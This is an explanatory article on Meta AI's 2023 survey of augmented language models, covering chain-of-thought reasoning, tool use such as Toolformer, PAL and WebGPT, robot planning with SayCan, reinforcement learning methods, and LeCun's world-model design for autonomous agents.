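# "Augmented Language Models: a Survey" (Meta AI, 2023) and its influence on research into AI agents

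## What did the survey argue, and what did it mean by reasoning, tools and actions?

*Augmented Language Models* (2023), by Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, reviews ways to extend language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that they work through problems in steps, call outside software and carry out actions. The survey calls these extended systems augmented language models, or ALMs. Thirteen researchers wrote it, nearly all at Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 15 February 2023 and published a longer version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that June. The June version adds passages on the cost of tools and on ethics, and corrects the formula behind the term ALM.

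A language model (LM) learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is the text the model receives as input for a prediction. Given the context "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". To produce a whole answer, software runs the model on the context to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A plain model's predictions therefore depend only on the context and the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. A model with a great many parameters is called a large language model (LLM).

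Meta was in a hurry when the paper came out. In November 2022 it had released Galactica, a language model for science, which drew both admiration and heavy criticism for producing made-up information. Meta took it down, as Thomas Scialom, one of the survey's authors, recounted on the Super Data Science podcast (*SDS 713*, 2023). ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Galactica, and Meta's leadership then wanted a ChatGPT of its own as soon as possible, Scialom told the Latent Space podcast in July 2024. Meanwhile, colleagues in the Paris office were building LLaMA, which Meta announced later in February 2023. At least two of the survey's authors worked on it. Edouard Grave co-led its development, according to a 2023 press release from Kyutai, the French laboratory Grave later joined, and Meta AI lists Baptiste Rozière among its contributors. Six of the survey's thirteen authors had also just finished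 Toolformer, a model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other software, which went online six days before the survey.

The survey can't be credited to Meta's Paris office alone. Its title page lists only "Meta AI" and Universitat Pompeu Fabra, in Barcelona, as affiliations. Rozière worked in Paris, as did the first author, Mialon, a postdoctoral researcher under Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and also one of the thirteen authors. Dessì was finishing a doctorate shared between Pompeu Fabra and Meta's Paris laboratory. But Raileanu (2023), in a CV from the same month, gave London as the place of work.

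### The diagnosis

Mialon and colleagues started from familiar complaints about language models. The models produce plausible falsehoods (hallucinations), get arithmetic wrong, and make mistakes in the middle of otherwise sound chains of reasoning. Many of their abilities had appeared only at very large sizes, so capable models were expensive to train and hard to keep up to date.

The survey traced all of these problems to one "fundamental defect", which is that developers train a single set of weights to predict text from a limited context. The weights have to supply whatever the context lacks. For example, the words "The mayor of Lyon is" don't determine the next word. If the weights don't hold the name, the model produces a likely-looking one, and a reader can't tell the difference from the text alone. Since almost any fact might be missing from the context, a model that relies on its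 weights needs an enormous number of them. The remedy is therefore to put better material into the context.

For factual knowledge the diagnosis had good support. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Atlas*, noted that huge parameter counts seemed necessary for tasks that depend on stored knowledge, and built a model that looks up documents instead. Mialon and colleagues described Atlas as strong at learning from a few examples although it was orders of magnitude smaller than many other models. (Four of its ten authors also wrote the survey, so this was partly a group generalising from its own results.)

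Arithmetic errors are harder to explain by a short context, because an addition problem already contains everything the answer depends on. The survey cites a finding that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, could not add numbers larger than those in its training data, even when the prompt included examples with every step written out. The model seems to have lacked a procedure more than a piece of information. A calculator fixes such errors, but that doesn't show that a short context caused them.

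Mialon and colleagues gave two explanations for why language models produce falsehoods, and never quite reconciled them. In the introduction, they attributed the problem to the models' weights and limited context. In the discussion, they called the training objective "arguably responsible" for text that is plausible but untrue, and adding a search engine does not change that objective. They also conceded that there was "surprisingly little evidence" that retrieval made models more truthful, partly because so much on the web is false.

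The limit on context has risen considerably since then. In July 2024, Scialom described on Latent Space a new Llama 3 model with a context of 128,000 tokens. This weakens the complaint about length more than the complaint about content, because the right document still has to be put into the context.

### Reasoning, tools and actions

*Reasoning*, as Mialon and colleagues used the word, means splitting a task into simpler subtasks that the model can solve by itself or with a tool. In one of their examples, Amy takes four minutes to climb to the top of a water slide and one minute to slide down, and the model has to work out how many times she can slide before it closes in 15 minutes. The model first writes out a smaller question, how long one trip takes, and answers that it takes five minutes. It then uses that answer to solve the original problem, 15 ÷ 5 = 3. Researchers use the term "chain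 of thought" for the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

"Augmented Language Models: a Survey" called this reasoning because the field already did, but acknowledged that the word might be "an abuse of language" and did not claim that the model reasoned in the ordinary sense. It said the model might just be producing a longer context that made the right tokens more likely. So it also gave a more pragmatic definition, in which reasoning means giving the model more computation steps before it answers.

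A model that wrote a paragraph of filler before answering would meet the pragmatic definition of reasoning but not the other. The survey cites real examples from work on Minerva, Google's mathematical model, in which correct answers sometimes followed steps that made no sense. In such cases the extra text may have helped the model, but not through the decomposition that a reader sees on the page. The survey acknowledges that how far models actually use their stated steps remains "poorly understood".

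A *tool* is an external module that the model calls, typically through a rule or a special token, and whose output is added to the context. For example, a model writing that 400 out of 1,400 participants passed a test can request the division 400/1,400 before giving the percentage. Software outside the model pauses the writing, runs a calculator and inserts the result, 0.29. The model then continues with "29%". The definition also covers document search, code interpreters, physics simulators and neural networks, including the same language model called a second time.

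To *act* is to call a tool that changes the state of something, virtual or physical, and to observe the result. For example, in WebShop, a simulated online store that the survey describes, a model gets a shopping instruction, enters a search, reads the results, chooses attributes such as colour and buys the product. Its actions and observations are all text, so each new page can be added to the context and inform the next step.

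The line between using a tool and acting is blurry. The survey sometimes called any tool call an action, acknowledging "a slight abuse of term", even when nothing outside the model changed. It also gave web search as an example of acting, although a query barely changes the web. The most natural reading is that the search changes the browser session, because the model is now on a different page with different links to follow.

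The survey covers reasoning, tools and actions together partly because its authors expected reasoning and tools to make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a model may correctly recall when a celebrity was born and died, and still get the age at death wrong. The model has to split the question into parts to reach a subtraction, which a calculator can then do correctly.

There is also a more basic reason to group reasoning, tools and actions together, and it fits the survey's diagnosis. A written intermediate step, a retrieved document, a calculator's result and a report from a robot all add text to the context, which the model then uses to predict the next token.

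The survey linked tools to actions because a model calls both in the same way. Mialon and colleagues saw "seemingly no difference" between a model writing Python code to do a sum and writing Python code to move a robot arm. They were right about the model, which outputs tokens in both cases, so a developer who has connected it to a code interpreter has already done much of the work of connecting it to a machine. But the physical consequences differ, because a robot can't undo dropping a glass the way software can discard a wrong sum.

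### Why a new name?

Researchers generally define language modelling as predicting missing tokens from a context. Mialon and colleagues asked whether a model that writes intermediate steps or has access to the internet is still doing only that.

"Augmented Language Models: a Survey" begins with training text. It says that ordinary text preserves only "the logs" of the thoughts behind it, because people who write down a conclusion rarely write down how they reached it. Developers can train a model further on text designed to include the missing steps, so that it learns from something other than ordinary language. The survey immediately acknowledges a problem with this distinction, which is that the model's task is still to predict the next token.

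Their stronger argument is about probability. Given the text so far, $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, a plain model computes $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability that the next token is $x_t$, in one run of the network. Multiplying these probabilities along a document gives the document's probability. Perplexity, a standard score for language models, is calculated from the same probabilities and is lower when they are higher.

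With tools, the next visible token depends on what the model calls before writing it, and on what comes back. To get the token's probability one has to add up the possibilities:

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \sum_c p(c \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \cdot p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, c)$$

Here $c$ is a tool use. Each term multiplies the chance of that tool use by the chance of the token once its result is in the context. Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Suppose the model calls the calculator with probability 0.9 and then writes "29" with probability 0.95, while with probability 0.1 it makes no call and writes "29" with probability 0.2. The total is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. (In February the authors had written the weight as a bare $p(c)$, as if a calculator call were equally likely after a column of figures and after a line of poetry. The June formula makes it depend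 on the text.)

A sum of two terms is easy to compute, but the June version explains why the sum for a real system may be impossible to compute. It has to cover every possible use of every tool, and for many tools there is no usable model of how likely a given output is. For example, the same web query can return different pages on different days, because both the web and the search algorithm keep changing. A frozen copy of the web would solve this, but users generally want the current one.

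Calls can also be nested. A model might open a web page, apply another tool to the text on it, and use the result to refine its query. With five tools and calls nested five deep, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of tools. A computer could try them all for each token, but slowly. If each call could also use any of a hundred queries, there would be 500⁵ possible sequences, about 31 trillion.

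Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had already encountered this problem in *Toolformer*. They did not report their model's perplexity with tools enabled, and explained in a footnote that summing over all potential calls was intractable.

The argument does not show that the network inside such a system is no longer a language model. Schick and colleagues trained a network to use tools and, with tool calls disabled, measured a perplexity of 10.3 on a collection of Wikipedia articles and 10.5 on held-out web text. A copy trained on the same texts without any tool calls scored exactly the same on both, so learning to use tools had not measurably worsened the network's ability to predict text. With tools enabled, computing the probability of the next token still takes one ordinary run of the network once a call and its result are in the context. Only the probability of the visible text becomes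 hard to compute, when the calls are hidden and could have been anything.

Hidden reasoning creates the same difficulty even without tools. Latent Space puts GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵⁰ possible chains of thought only ten tokens long, far too many to sum over. Statisticians routinely work with models whose sums can't be computed exactly. They estimate the answer by running the model many times and averaging the results, so an intractable sum is a poor reason to say that a model has become a different kind of thing.

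The point about the web is more convincing. A tool use consists of a query and a result, and its probability is the probability of the query given the text multiplied by the probability of the result given the query. The network computes the first probability, but the second depends on the state of the internet and can't be computed from the weights and the text alone. The same network with the same prompt can therefore give different predictions on different days. This means that the network combined with its search engine is not just a function that maps text to probabilities, although the network on its own still is.

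The survey's label "augmented" covers some systems that are language models in the strict sense, meaning that they define a fixed probability for every next token, and some that are not. A model whose only tool is a calculator still meets this definition, even if the probabilities are tedious to work out, because a calculator always gives the same result for the same sum. A model with a live browser does not, because the pages it reads can change.

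*Reimagining Retrieval Augmented Language Models for Answering Queries* (2023) uses the term "semi-parametric" rather than "augmented" for language models that look up documents. These models' predictions draw partly on their weights and partly on external data.

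## How were language models taught to reason, use tools and act?

### From a direct answer to a program

The survey explains several methods with the same question. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have now? The question comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Wang and colleagues gave a model a solved problem about tennis balls, then asked about the apples. When the solved problem showed only its answer, the model wrongly answered 27. When it also showed the working, the model wrote out its own steps, subtracting 20 from 23 to get 3 and then adding 6, and correctly answered 9.

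For the models Wei and colleagues tested, the content of the reasoning steps seems to have mattered, not just the extra computation that came with writing them. Having the models write a row of dots before answering, as long as the equation the problem called for, made almost no difference to accuracy, and neither did having them write the reasoning after the answer. The results therefore seem to favour the survey's main definition of reasoning, splitting a task into simpler parts, over its pragmatic definition, which requires only more computation.

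Chain of thought helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found that 46% were nearly right, with errors such as a faulty calculation or a missing step. The rest misunderstood the problem or reasoned incoherently.

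Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, went after the faulty calculations. Their prompts show solved problems as short Python programs with the final answers left out, so the model writes a program and a Python interpreter works out the result. For the cafeteria, the program would look something like this:

```python
apples_initial = 23
apples_used = 20
apples_bought = 6
answer = apples_initial - apples_used + apples_bought
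```

The interpreter returns 9, but it can't check whether the program fits the question. The February version of the survey reprinted PAL's tennis-ball example with a multiplication sign in place of a plus sign, so running that line would have given 30 balls instead of 11.

Mialon and colleagues compared these methods on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17% of them when it answered directly, 54% with chain of thought, and 58% with chain of thought and a calculator. PAL solved 72%, but it ran on a different model, OpenAI's Codex, which Gao and colleagues found could solve 65.6% with chain of thought alone. A fair estimate of what Python added is therefore about 6 points, rather than the 14-point gap between PAL and PaLM with a calculator.

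GSM8K also has very easy arithmetic, since half of its numbers are integers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues made a harder version by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain of thought with Codex fell to 23.1%, while PAL still solved 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they checked, the model's written reasoning had hardly changed, which suggests that it planned correctly but made arithmetic errors. This is good evidence for the survey's idea that models use reasoning to split up a problem and tools to get each part right.

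These scores are now out of date. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and no tools scored 63.2% on about half of the GSM8K test problems. That is higher than PaLM's 54%, with less than a sixtieth of the parameters.

### Retrieval, browsing and robots

Atlas, the document-reading model from the previous section, gets its facts from a retriever. The retriever is a neural network that turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, then picks the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. The language model reads those documents along with the question. Izacard and colleagues trained the retriever and the language model together. With only 64 training examples, Atlas correctly answered over 42% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It beat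 a model with 540 billion parameters by 3%, although it was 50 times smaller. However, Atlas retrieves documents for every question and always uses the question itself as the query, so it can't try different words if the search finds nothing useful.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. At each step, the model reads a summary that includes the question and the visible part of the page, then writes one command. It can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Software carries out the command and prepares the next summary. When browsing ends, the model writes an answer with references, using the passages it quoted. People preferred the best version's answers to those of humans using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

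A plan that is sensible in general may be impossible in the room where a robot is standing. If someone spills a drink, for example, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) limited the model to a list of skills that the robot had already learned. Their system, SayCan, scores each skill by multiplying two probabilities. PaLM supplies the probability that the skill is a sensible next step, and another network estimates the probability that the robot will succeed at it from where it is.

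Suppose, with invented numbers, that PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With no sponge in view, their chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The software adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again, until the model chooses "done".

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen where the robot had trained. SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, the share planned correctly fell only to 81%, but the share carried out fell to 60%. Without the estimates of success, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The language model caused about two thirds of SayCan's errors. On long tasks it often stopped too early, for example after bringing one object out of two. The model also got no direct report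 on whether a skill had worked.

### Four ways to teach a model

Chain of thought, PAL and SayCan all rely on a handful of *examples in the prompt*. This requires no training, and a developer can give the same model a different tool by changing the prompt. But the method needs a large model, and as Mialon and colleagues pointed out, results depend heavily on the choice of examples and even on their order. The context window also limits the number of examples, and the model has to process them again with every question because it loses the skill without them.

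*Fine-tuning on demonstrations* stores the skill in the model's weights instead. WebGPT's commands were not in GPT-3's training data, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the browser and trained the model to copy them. Demonstrations take a lot of human time, and copying people is unlikely to produce a model much better than they are. So the team also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one this second model scored highest. This method requires no further training of WebGPT, but every answer takes far more computation.

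*Bootstrapping* replaces most of the demonstrations with reasoning that the model writes itself. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with ten worked examples and thousands of questions that had answers but no working. Their model wrote a chain of thought for each question. They kept only the chains that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on those, and repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly.

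With STaR's filter, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving once it can't solve any new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the right answer as a hint, asked for a chain of reasoning that led there, and trained it on that chain as if there had been no hint. The filter also checks only the answer, not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a worthless chain followed by a random guess would pass one time in five.

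*Reinforcement learning* (RL) rewards a model for good outcomes, so nobody has to show it the right output. This suits tools, because ordinary training has to calculate how a small change in the weights would change the result, which is impossible through a search engine. RL only needs a score at the end, such as 1 for buying the right product and 0 otherwise. But someone has to define that score, and Mialon and colleagues warned that training could be slow and unstable. In WebGPT, RL helped less than choosing the best of many answers. When each was compared with a model that only copied demonstrations, people preferred the RL model 58% of the time and the best-of-64 version 68% of the time.

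STaR is closer to RL than it looks. Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates this standard RL update:

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $\hat r_i$ the model's chain of thought, $\hat y_i$ its answer and $y_i$ the right answer. The last factor is the change to the weights that would make this chain and answer more likely. The factor before it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so multiplying by it has the same effect as discarding every chain that leads to a wrong answer.

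### Toolformer

To train Toolformer, Schick and colleagues wrote a few examples for each tool and otherwise used ordinary web text. They counted a tool call as useful if its result helped the model predict the text that followed, so the training needed neither known answers nor human scores.

They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and prompted it to insert possible calls into existing documents. By default, they considered places where the model gave at least a 5% probability to starting a call, and sampled up to five calls at each. Software then ran all the calls. To filter them, Schick and colleagues measured the model's loss on the next few tokens, which is lower when the model gives the real text a higher probability. They kept a call only if

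$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

$L^+$ is the loss when the model is given the call and its result. $L^-$ is the loss without the call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The call without a result is included because the wording of a query can itself be a hint. The threshold $\tau$ was normally 1.0, but 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced few useful calls.

Take the earlier example of the 400 out of 1,400 participants who passed a test, now with invented probabilities. The model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without a call, 0.08 after seeing the unanswered call "400 / 1400", and 0.9 after seeing the result, 0.29. The loss covers five tokens, and the first has a weight of one third. If the other four add 0.1 in every case, the losses are:

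- no call: −ln(0.05)/3 + 0.1 ≈ 1.10
- call without its result: −ln(0.08)/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.94
- call with its result: −ln(0.9)/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.14

So $L^-$ is 0.94, $L^+$ is 0.14 and the difference is about 0.8. The calculator call passes its threshold of 0.5 but would have failed the usual threshold of 1.0.

The filter isn't perfect. In one document, the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!" led to a Wikipedia search that returned a page about a 1971 pop single. The irrelevant result still lowered the loss by 0.92, just short of the threshold. The filter is also wasteful, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. Schick and colleagues then put the surviving calls back into the documents and fine-tuned GPT-J on them.

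Toolformer had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. It scored 33.8, 11.5 and 53.5 on three subsets of LAMA, a test of completing factual statements. This was 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points higher than the best GPT-J baseline, which was Toolformer with its tool calls switched off. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 26.8, 7.0 and 39.8. On three sets of maths problems, Toolformer scored more than twice as high as GPT-3.

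The comparison of sizes slightly overstates Toolformer's performance, because it sent 98.1% of the LAMA questions to Atlas, a question-answering system that was itself a language model with roughly 11 billion parameters. When Schick and colleagues removed Atlas for three question-answering tests, Toolformer relied mostly on a simple Wikipedia search and scored lower than GPT-3 on all three. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Toolformer scored 48.8 and GPT-3 scored 65.9.

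Toolformer could also make only one call per input. This limit stopped it from calling tools endlessly, but it also stopped it from using one tool's output in a call to another. For example, the best way to find out which team Cristiano Ronaldo plays for now is to look up the date and then ask about that date. Removing the limit would not have been enough, because the training method sampled each call independently and so produced no examples of such chains.

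### When is a tool worth calling?

Mialon and colleagues asked which things a model should remember and which it should look up or compute. They thought it obvious that a model needs a tool for 213443³⁴⁴ and shouldn't need one for 1 + 2 or the location of the Eiffel Tower. For cases in between, they suggested using the model's own uncertainty, so that it could answer alone when confident and call a tool when not. This relies on the model being well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right.

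Toolformer learned some of this without direct training. When Schick and colleagues allowed a call only if starting one was the model's most likely next token, it made calls on 40.3% of the questions in T-REx, which showed the largest gain of the three LAMA subsets. It scored 44.3 on the questions it answered without a call, compared with 34.9 over all questions with calls switched off, so it tended to skip calls on questions it could already answer. In the main experiments, starting a call only had to be among the ten most likely next tokens. The model then called a tool on 98.1% of the questions, and its overall score rose from 47.8 to 53.5. The test did not penalize calls, so there was no reason to limit them.

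Using tools costs money and takes time. The survey proposed building a budget for each tool into the training loss, so that each call would be penalized for its price and delay. Toolformer's threshold already has a slightly similar effect, because a call is kept as a training example only if it lowers the loss by a minimum amount. However, Schick and colleagues chose the thresholds to get enough training examples, not to reflect what the tools cost.

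With RL, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each tool call. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and loses 0.1 for a search (invented numbers again). If searching raises the chance of a right answer from 95% to 97%, the expected reward falls from 0.95 to 0.87, so the model should rely on memory. If searching raises the chance from 30% to 80%, the expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.70, so the model should search. Wang and colleagues tried a related scheme in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (2025), shrinking the reward for a right answer as the number of calls grew. Their models made far fewer calls at similar accuracy. However, the scheme only counts calls, so it treats a slow, expensive search the same as a quick sum.

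Training for accuracy can also damage the calibration that the survey suggested using. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as an "accuracy-first" approach that often greatly worsens calibration. A plausible reason is that STaR trains only on successful chains, so the model never sees an example of justified doubt.

### Reinforcement learning after the survey

Mialon and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly used RL to teach language models to act, not to reason, and named STaR as the closest exception. This was a fair description of early 2023 but is now out of date. The best-known turning point is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through RL without first seeing any worked examples. Programs checked its answers to maths problems and ran tests on its code. During training, its accuracy on AIME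 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave R1 a few thousand worked examples before the RL.

DeepSeek's method also uses wrong answers, which STaR discards. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the right chain more likely and the three wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, the model still learns nothing from them, the problem Zelikman and colleagues had tried to solve with hints.

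Researchers soon applied the same training method to tools. Search-R1 (2025) lets a model reason, search, read the results and search again before it answers, and rewards it for a correct final answer. The loss excludes the retrieved text because the model didn't write it. A model trained this way can learn to rephrase a query that failed, which Toolformer couldn't learn to do.

None of these methods quite achieves the fully self-supervised tool learning that the survey called for. RL with checkable rewards removes the need for most demonstrations, but someone still has to supply problems with known answers or tests. Toolformer needed only ordinary text. It tried inserting tool calls into the text and kept those that helped it predict the words that followed.

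Luo and colleagues described a calculator, a search engine and a translator to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, without giving any examples of their use. The model tried questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and they fine-tuned it on its successful attempts, which they identified using known answers. When they trained it only on successes that involved a tool, it called tools far too often. Its rate of calls on GSM8K rose from 7.2% to 75.2%, while its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. Accuracy also fell on two other datasets, and rose slightly only on PopQA, which has questions about obscure subjects.

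Adding examples that the model had solved without tools to the training data worked better. The model then scored 3.7 points higher on PopQA than the original model without tools, but 1.9 points lower on GSM8K. Luo and colleagues explain the mixed results by saying that the model already knew enough to answer most of the easier questions, where a badly chosen tool call could only do harm. They ran only one round of self-training on a fairly small dataset, so more rounds might improve the results.

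## Did the authors expect autonomous agents, and what risks did they see?

Mialon and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they "expect important advances in the direction of LMs as autonomous agents". An agent here is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its actions based on what it observes. They later asked how close an augmented language model already came to being an agent, comparing it with a design that Yann LeCun, one of the survey's authors, had published about eight months earlier.

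### How a language model fits LeCun's design

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asked how machines could learn as efficiently as animals and humans. His answer centres on a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. People can predict from their grasp of physics that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, while a self-driving system without that knowledge may need thousands of trials to learn this.

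In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then gives those states a score called energy, which is high for pain or danger. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest energy, carries out its first action, and repeats the process with the next observation.

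Mialon and colleagues matched the parts like this:

| LeCun's module | What it does | Counterpart in an augmented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | The weights |
| World model | Predicts future states | The weights |
| Actor | Proposes and chooses actions | The weights, which produce the tokens that call tools |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, current and predicted states | The context |
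| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for a task | Perhaps the prompt, such as "You are a kind and helpful assistant" |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is | Possibly perplexity plus the cost of reasoning and tools |

The cost is the weakest match. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether a shopping agent bought the right product. LeCun's agent also uses its cost to choose each action, whereas a language model's training loss normally applies only during training. Rewards in reinforcement learning are a closer match because they score outcomes, although they too are usually limited to training.

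The survey was also more favorable to language models than LeCun had been on his own. He had called their common sense "very shallow" because they have no direct experience of the world that text describes. The survey described their weights as containing a world model but did not discuss how good it was.

LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal, and Mialon and colleagues found its counterpart "elusive". LeCun had also written that giving a large language model a new goal on the fly was "essentially impossible". Prompts have worked well enough that people now routinely give agents new goals in a sentence or two. But an agent's instructions therefore share the context with everything it reads, which has turned out to be a serious security problem.

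### Can a model plan one token at a time?

LeCun's agent plans at several levels. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. The top-level plan is to fetch the ingredients, mix them, ladle batter into a pan and flip the crêpe. Each step then becomes a goal for the level below, down to the movements of the cook's hands. In simplified form, the agent at each level looks for

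$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is an action, $f$ is the world model, $s_t$ is the state it predicts after that action, and $C$ is the energy of that state. Suppose a robot has to carry eggs across a kitchen with a wet floor. Say walking straight across has an energy of 1 for the first step and 10 for the likely fall, 11 in total, and going round has an energy of 2 for each of two steps, 4 in total. The robot should go round, but it can only work this out if its world model predicts the fall.

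A language model produces one token after another without an explicit search of this kind. Mialon and colleagues therefore concluded that on LeCun's view it "cannot reason", and might be limited to what psychologists call System 1 tasks, which need only quick, reflexive thinking. They were unsure whether pushing existing methods further would produce System 2 thinking, which is slower and deliberate. Their conclusion is in tension with their introduction, where they called reasoning in language models "akin to planning" as LeCun defined it.

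The objection is about how a model arrives at an answer, so it doesn't settle how good the answer will be. A model may produce a good first step without comparing whole plans, just as a strong chess player often finds a good move at a glance. Developers can also add a search outside the model, as WebGPT's best-of-64 method already did in a crude form.

WebDreamer, a later web agent, comes much closer to LeCun's idea. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a language model predicts the result of each possible click or text entry, and the system searches through the predicted pages before choosing an action. It did better on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, than agents that only reacted to the current page. *World Models* leaves open whether knowledge learned from text is enough for reliable planning in complex environments.

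The survey's example of a task that might stay out of reach was writing a research paper. A researcher starts with some results and an angle, gets new ideas from reading related work, and revises the plan while keeping the whole paper in mind. A language model couldn't stay consistent over more text than it could process at once, and two conversations with the same model could contradict each other. Mialon and colleagues thought more computation and longer contexts might help, but they also suggested building models around an energy function, as LeCun had proposed.

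Developers have mostly chosen more computation and longer contexts, and this has worked better than the survey's caution suggested. By late 2026, agents built around language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of AI research. Some of this research uses a language model as the world model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes research ideas, and another, with fixed weights, uses records of real experiments to predict how those ideas will turn out. The system adds the actual outcomes of a few top-rated ideas to the records, which improves later predictions.

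### Controller or language module?

The survey treated the language model as the central part of a general agent, but acknowledged another way to build one. It described two systems that played games.

In one system the survey discusses, a language model plans a sequence of goals in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, and a separate program carries them out. When the program fails, the language model explains the mistake and revises the plan. Another system is Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero has a separate planning model, trained by playing against itself, and uses its language model to talk to the other players. Mialon and colleagues expected language models to be central to future interactive systems, but left open whether they would run the whole system or only handle its language.

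SayCan, the kitchen robot from the previous section, falls somewhere in between, because its language model and a second network chose each step together.

For software and office work, the Minecraft arrangement has clearly done better so far. In a typical agent today, the language model receives the goal, chooses the tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. This probably works better because it doesn't need a special planner for each kind of task. Cicero's planner could practise by playing many games because Diplomacy has fixed rules and a score, but a planner can't practise sorting out a company's accounts that way.

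### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun has kept to his 2022 position. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. His new company, AMI, develops world models and has raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding.

Part of LeCun's original argument was that a language model can assign a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens, but a video model can't do the same for every possible next frame. Even a 10-by-10 image whose pixels are only black or white has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. He therefore wants models to predict an abstract summary of the next scene that leaves out irrelevant details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a roadside tree.

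Those numbers make the argument look stronger than it is. A language model builds a document one token at a time, without listing every possible document, and a model can build an image in pieces too. So the argument gives a good reason to think that predicting every detail of a video is wasteful, but not that it is impossible.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun acknowledged that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he said involve predictable sequences. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported his remarks in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He pointed out that nobody had built a car that could drive itself anywhere without human help, although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. This is probably his best evidence, because it concerns the physical world, where agents built around language models have made less progress than in software.

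LeCun made this case most recently on 30 November on another Chinese site, Sina (新浪网), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He compared the text used to train a large model with what a small child sees. He put the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounded to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, for a total of about 115 terabytes. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

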